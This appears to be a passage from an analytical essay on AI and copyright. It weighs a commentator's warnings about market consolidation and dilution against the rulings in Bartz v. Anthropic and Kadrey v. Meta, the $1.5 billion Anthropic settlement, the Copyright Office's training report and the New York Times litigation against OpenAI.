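Individuals do seem to gain, as Altman suggested, and the least experienced may gain the most. The findings also give some support to Krietzberg's fear of a less varied culture. But none of the studies measured who gets paid, which is what he mainly meant by consolidation. His claim that a few developers will collect the money is a forecast, and his item on venture capital in the same issue complicates it. There he noted that providers such as DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models, were offering "equivalent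 performance at radically reduced prices". Developers that give their models away make it harder for a few subscription businesses to control the market, although human illustrators may still lose commissions.

Krietzberg presents this as a point about culture, but it is closer to a legal argument than anything he says about the brain is. The harm he describes is market dilution, which could count under the fourth fair use factor, though he never makes that connection. An author using this argument in court would need evidence of lost sales or falling prices in their own market, and Krietzberg gives no figures.

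Defenders of fair use agree that consolidation is a danger but draw the opposite conclusion. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes a California bill that would make developers identify and disclose the registered works in their training data. Its objection, which Joe Mullin set out in a June 2026 Techdirt post, is that nobody can fully comply. The Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works, and owners can register some of them, such as proprietary software, without making their contents public. Mullin argued that, to the extent that developers did comply, the law would lock in the power of the largest AI companies.

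That bill concerns disclosure, but a duty to license would make the same worry more serious. OpenAI and Google can afford lawyers, negotiators and large advance payments to publishers, but a start-up or a university laboratory often can't. This argument is limited because computing power already costs enough to keep most newcomers from training the largest models, and because Congress could exempt small developers or set up a collective licence with fees based on revenue. But a licensing rule without such provisions could leave creators with modest payments and even fewer companies to sell to. Krietzberg doesn't say in the essay whether he wants compulsory licences, opt-in consent or something else, so it isn't clear how he would avoid that result.

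## Court rulings, settlements and his work at Puck since June 2025

Krietzberg announced his move to Puck on 3 June 2025. Later that month, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on whether training a language model on books is fair use. He has discussed the subject since, but very little of this is available to non-subscribers.

### Copyright in his Puck work

The piece closest to his April essay is a three-way debate from August 2025, "Will America Learn to Love A.I. Slop?" ("slop" means low-quality AI output). According to the teaser, AI threatens "Hollywood, publishing, and even the music industry", and Krietzberg debates "whether consumers or the courts will fight back" with Eriq Gardner, who writes the legal newsletter The Rainmaker, and Julia Alexander, who covers streaming. In a post that Krietzberg shared, the writer, apparently Gardner, complained that arguments about AI and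 entertainment are "fixated on content production" and asked about the industry's gatekeepers. The debate presumably covered the companies that choose and recommend shows and songs as well as those that make them. The teaser doesn't show which side Krietzberg took.

The question followed naturally from his April prediction of a market full of cheap, passable content. That market will only develop if audiences accept the content and courts let companies make it. Disney and Universal had already sued Midjourney that June over images of characters such as Darth Vader and the Minions.

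Krietzberg also discussed the first of the two San Francisco rulings, Bartz v. Anthropic, on a podcast four days after the judge issued it. Puck's show notes call it a "landmark case" and say that he breaks down its "major implications", but they don't list those implications.

Despite its title, his podcast appearance in Audible's *The Altman Lawsuit-palooza & OpenAI Bailout Fears* is about families who say ChatGPT drove users towards suicidal delusions, not about copyright. On 5 September 2025, when authors announced a $1.5 billion settlement with Anthropic, he was promoting an article about a therapy chatbot. Puck's teaser for his January 2026 look at the year ahead mentions mass adoption, a steep contraction and Apple, but not copyright.

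This means that the rulings can only be compared with what Krietzberg wrote before he joined Puck. He may still have written about the settlement, because each issue of The Hidden Layer has several items and the headline names only a few. If he didn't, Gardner's beat gave him a good reason to leave the lawsuits to a colleague.

### Why Anthropic won on training and lost on piracy

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, in August 2024. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books from Books3 and the shadow libraries Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Later it spent millions of dollars on printed books, many of them second-hand, then cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept the files in a central library for general purposes, including training, according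 to Goodwin's *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* (2025).

Judge William Alsup, who had also heard Oracle's suit against Google over Java code, ruled on 23 June 2025. He treated Anthropic's copying as three separate uses.

Alsup ruled that copying books to train Claude was fair use. He called it "exceedingly transformative" because the model learned from the books to produce different text. The authors did not claim that Claude had given users infringing copies of their work, so he had to decide only whether Anthropic's copying of their books was lawful.

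Scanning the purchased books was also fair use. Anthropic had paid for each copy, destroyed it and kept one digital replacement, which it did not share outside the company.

Alsup ruled that keeping the pirated books in the library was not fair use. Anthropic argued that the downloads were excused because the books were ultimately for training. Alsup disagreed, since the company had kept pirated books even after deciding not to train on them. He treated the library as a separate use that directly replaced copies Anthropic could have bought. He wrote that paying for a book later would not remove liability for the theft, though it might reduce the damages.

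Publishers Weekly's *Federal Judge Rules AI Training Is Fair Use in Anthropic Copyright Case* summarised the training ruling as covering "legally acquired" books. Alsup's reasoning was slightly more favourable to Anthropic, because he judged the training separately from how the company got the books. Downloading pirated copies was unlawful, but that did not make training on them unlawful.

Understanding AI wrote that the decision, if it survived an appeal, would give AI companies "a clear blueprint" for lawful training. A company that follows it buys books, scans them and trains on the scans without needing the author's permission. If the copies are second-hand, the author earns nothing. The decision therefore rejects Krietzberg's complaint about unpaid creators as a legal argument, at least for books the developer bought.

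### The $1.5 billion settlement

Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic still faced a trial over the pirated library. In July Alsup let the three authors represent other owners whose books the company had downloaded from the two shadow libraries. The class eventually covered 482,460 works. Anthropic would have owed about $360 million at the statutory minimum of $750 per work, and more than $72 billion at the $150,000 maximum for wilful infringement. A jury could have chosen any amount in that range, a risk few companies would take even after winning the main legal argument.

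The two sides settled for $1.5 billion, slightly more than $3,000 per work, and a judge gave preliminary approval in September 2025, according to *Anthropic's Settlement With Authors May Be Potential Blueprint* (Gennaro, 2025). This is the largest copyright settlement on record. Ars Technica's *"First of its kind" AI settlement* (2025) reported that Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated copies. Anthropic did not have to destroy or retrain Claude.

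The agreement releases Anthropic only from claims over its past conduct, not from claims over Claude's output. To qualify, a book had to meet several conditions, including timely registration with the Copyright Office. These conditions help explain why seven million downloads, many of them duplicates, resulted in payment for fewer than half a million works.

Authors will usually get less than $3,000. The lawyers' fees come out of the same fund, and Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* put them at a quarter of it. That would leave about $2,300 per book, and an author who splits the money equally with a publisher would get less than $1,200. The whole settlement is less than 1% of the $170 billion in the headline of The Hidden Layer's 31 July 2025 issue, "Anthropic's $170B Stunner", which presumably refers to the company's expected valuation.

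NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* reported that a federal judge approved the settlement in July 2026 and that it involved more than 300,000 writers. Graeber told NPR he was proud that "a ragtag bunch of authors" had held together against Anthropic, but he hesitated to call the result an all-out win.

Some authors wanted more than the settlement offered and left the class. Six of them, including the journalist John Carreyrou, sued separately in December 2025, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update*. If they win, they could be awarded up to $150,000 per work.

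The settlement also removed the most likely route for an appeals court to review Alsup's decision. The decision remains one trial judge's opinion, which other judges don't have to follow. A judge in the same courthouse disagreed with much of it two days after Alsup ruled.

### Kadrey v. Meta and market dilution

Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. On 25 June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria granted Meta summary judgment on that claim. He agreed with Alsup that the training was highly transformative, but he thought market harm mattered more, and he ruled for Meta because the authors had not proved any.

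The plaintiffs had argued that they were harmed because Llama could regurgitate their books and because they lost licence fees for training. Meta's expert could not get Llama to produce more than 50 words from any of the books, even with prompts designed to extract text. Chhabria rejected the licence-fee argument as circular.

He thought a third argument, market dilution, could have won. He expected the harm to vary: human-written romance and spy novels seemed vulnerable, and new writers were at more risk than famous ones. But the authors had barely raised the argument and offered no meaningful evidence for it, while Meta's expert had found that Llama had no detectable effect on sales of their books.

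Chhabria therefore ruled for Meta, while saying that training on copyrighted work without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. He wrote that his decision showed only that these authors had "made the wrong arguments". Because the case was not a class action, the ruling bound only these thirteen authors. A separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them by torrent remained open.

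His theory is very close to what Krietzberg had written ten weeks earlier about "cheap, passable, but instantaneous" content. Both thought the main danger to creators was the volume of machine-made work, whether or not the output copied anything. But Krietzberg was mostly worried about a whole industry, while a court has to consider the market for the works in the lawsuit.

Even a novelist with falling sales would have trouble proving the cause. Readers might have moved to other human authors, or to television. The novelist might also have to show that the flood of AI fiction depended on training on copyrighted books, since a model trained only on old novels and licensed text might have produced much of it.

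The judges also disagreed about piracy. Alsup thought downloading a pirated book that the company could have bought was "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the company immediately used it for training and then deleted it. Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by their ultimate purpose, training. He said the source could still matter, for instance if the downloads had helped keep the pirate sites going, but the authors had no evidence of this.

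### Schoolchildren and language models

Alsup had rejected a version of the dilution argument. He wrote that the authors' complaint was no different from objecting that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works." Copyright law doesn't protect authors from that kind of competition. He also compared Claude to a reader who hopes to become a writer.

Chhabria responded directly to Alsup's analogy to teaching children to write, calling it "inapt." He wrote that teaching children "is not remotely like", in its effect on the market, building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time. He thought the analogy had led Alsup to brush aside the most important fair use factor.

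Krietzberg had attacked this comparison in April, but for a different reason from Chhabria's. Krietzberg objected that algorithms have no inner experiences. Chhabria's objection concerned speed and quantity, and would apply equally to a conscious machine. Alsup's version of the comparison relies on the idea that copyright law is meant to encourage more writers and more books, regardless of who learned from whom, so it doesn't depend on how minds work either.

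Each judge's argument has a weak point. Alsup compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, but children take years to learn and then write at human speed. The law has never had to deal with a learner that can produce a novel every few minutes. Chhabria didn't say when lawful competition becomes too much. Cheap paperbacks and self-publishing also brought many new books to market, and nobody thinks they infringed the old ones.

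President Trump sided with Alsup in a speech on 23 July 2025. He said that a person who reads a book gains knowledge without breaking copyright law, and that AI companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article they learn from. OpenAI and Google had submitted copyright proposals that spring for the AI action plan he was launching, but the plan did not address the issue. Krietzberg discussed the plan on a TWiT podcast about a week later.

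### The Copyright Office's report and its critics

The Copyright Office had taken a position on most of these questions the month before the rulings. In the third part of its AI study, released on 9 May 2025, it declined to call training fair or unfair in general. It said that training a non-commercial research model that doesn't reproduce its training data would probably be fair use, but that a company goes beyond fair use when it makes commercial use of "vast troves of copyrighted works" to produce competing content, especially if it obtained the works illegally. The office expected many real cases to fall in between.

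The office's view on piracy fell between those of the two judges. It wrote that knowingly using pirated books should count against a developer but should not decide the case on its own.

The office also rejected the comparison with human learning, on grounds closer to Krietzberg's. It said people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, filtered through their own personalities and memories, while training involves perfect copies that a machine can analyse almost instantly. It added that a student can't justify copying every book in a library as fair use by saying the copies are for learning.

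Market dilution drew the most criticism. The office admitted that it was in "uncharted territory" but reasoned that the fourth factor refers to any effect on the potential market. Critics answer that courts have usually asked whether the copy replaces the original. A parody can take sales from a song by mocking it, and the Supreme Court has said that this isn't the kind of harm copyright prevents. Critics argue that a new sea story that copies nothing from an old one is ordinary competition, and that counting it as harm would give authors some control over a whole genre. The office's supporters can reply that the copying at issue happened when the developer copied the old book in full to build the model, and that the fourth factor concerns the effect of that copying on the market.

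The report's standing is also uncertain. The office issued it as a "pre-publication version", and the administration dismissed the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter. TheWrap reported that the Writers Guild called the firing unlawful and demanded her immediate reinstatement. An appeals court let her return to work that September while her lawsuit continued. None of this affects the quality of the report's reasoning, but it gives a judge who disagrees with the report an easy excuse to ignore it.

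The office preferred to let the licensing market develop and thought government intervention premature. If licences proved impossible to negotiate for some kinds of work, it suggested considering collective schemes. These recommendations are more specific than anything in Krietzberg's essay.

### The Times case after March 2025

The New York Times and OpenAI spent much of the next year arguing about ChatGPT users' conversations. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. The newspapers wanted the chats as evidence of how often people use ChatGPT to get their articles.

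Altman raised the order in June at a live recording of a podcast co-hosted by Times writer Kevin Roose. He asked whether the hosts planned to discuss the paper's decision to sue OpenAI "because you don't like user privacy", as quoted in apicciano's *OpenAI's Sam Altman versus The New York Times*. This was an unfair description of the paper's motive, but the privacy problem was real because millions of people uninvolved in the lawsuit had deleted conversations believing they would disappear.

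The order to keep new chats ended that September. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had proposed a sample of that size when the newspapers wanted 120 million. It now objected that more than 99.99% of the chats were irrelevant. Judge Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026.

The logs could help either side. OpenAI's lawyer had told Stein a year earlier that the Times needed many thousands of queries to produce its examples of regurgitation. A sample of ordinary chats can show whether users ever get the same results. If 0.01% of the sample involved news articles, that would be 2,000 conversations. But if hardly any of those reproduced an article, the Times would find it harder to argue that ChatGPT's copies are taking its readers.

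The New York Times objects to more than regurgitation. In *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger*, which the Reuters Institute published, Sulzberger accused AI companies of "a brazen theft of intellectual property" that happens not just in training but "countless times every single day". Part of his complaint is about products that retrieve and summarise current articles. Alsup's and Chhabria's rulings on training don't settle whether this use of articles is fair use.

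Stein had rejected the Center for Investigative Reporting's argument that ChatGPT's abridgements of its articles infringed copyright, but in October 2025 he let the authors pursue a claim over ChatGPT's summaries of novels, including George R.R. Martin's. The two rulings can be reconciled because nobody owns the facts in a news story, while a novelist invents the characters and plot, and a detailed summary can copy much of both.

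In 2026, the Times amended its complaint for the third time, and that September OpenAI asked Stein for summary judgment on fair use. The California decisions don't bind him, but those of the federal appeals court in New York do. OpenAI can cite that court's 2015 approval of Google's book search, and the Times can cite its 2024 ruling against the Internet Archive, which had lent out scans of whole books for free. The court ruled against the Archive because readers could use the scans instead of buying the books.
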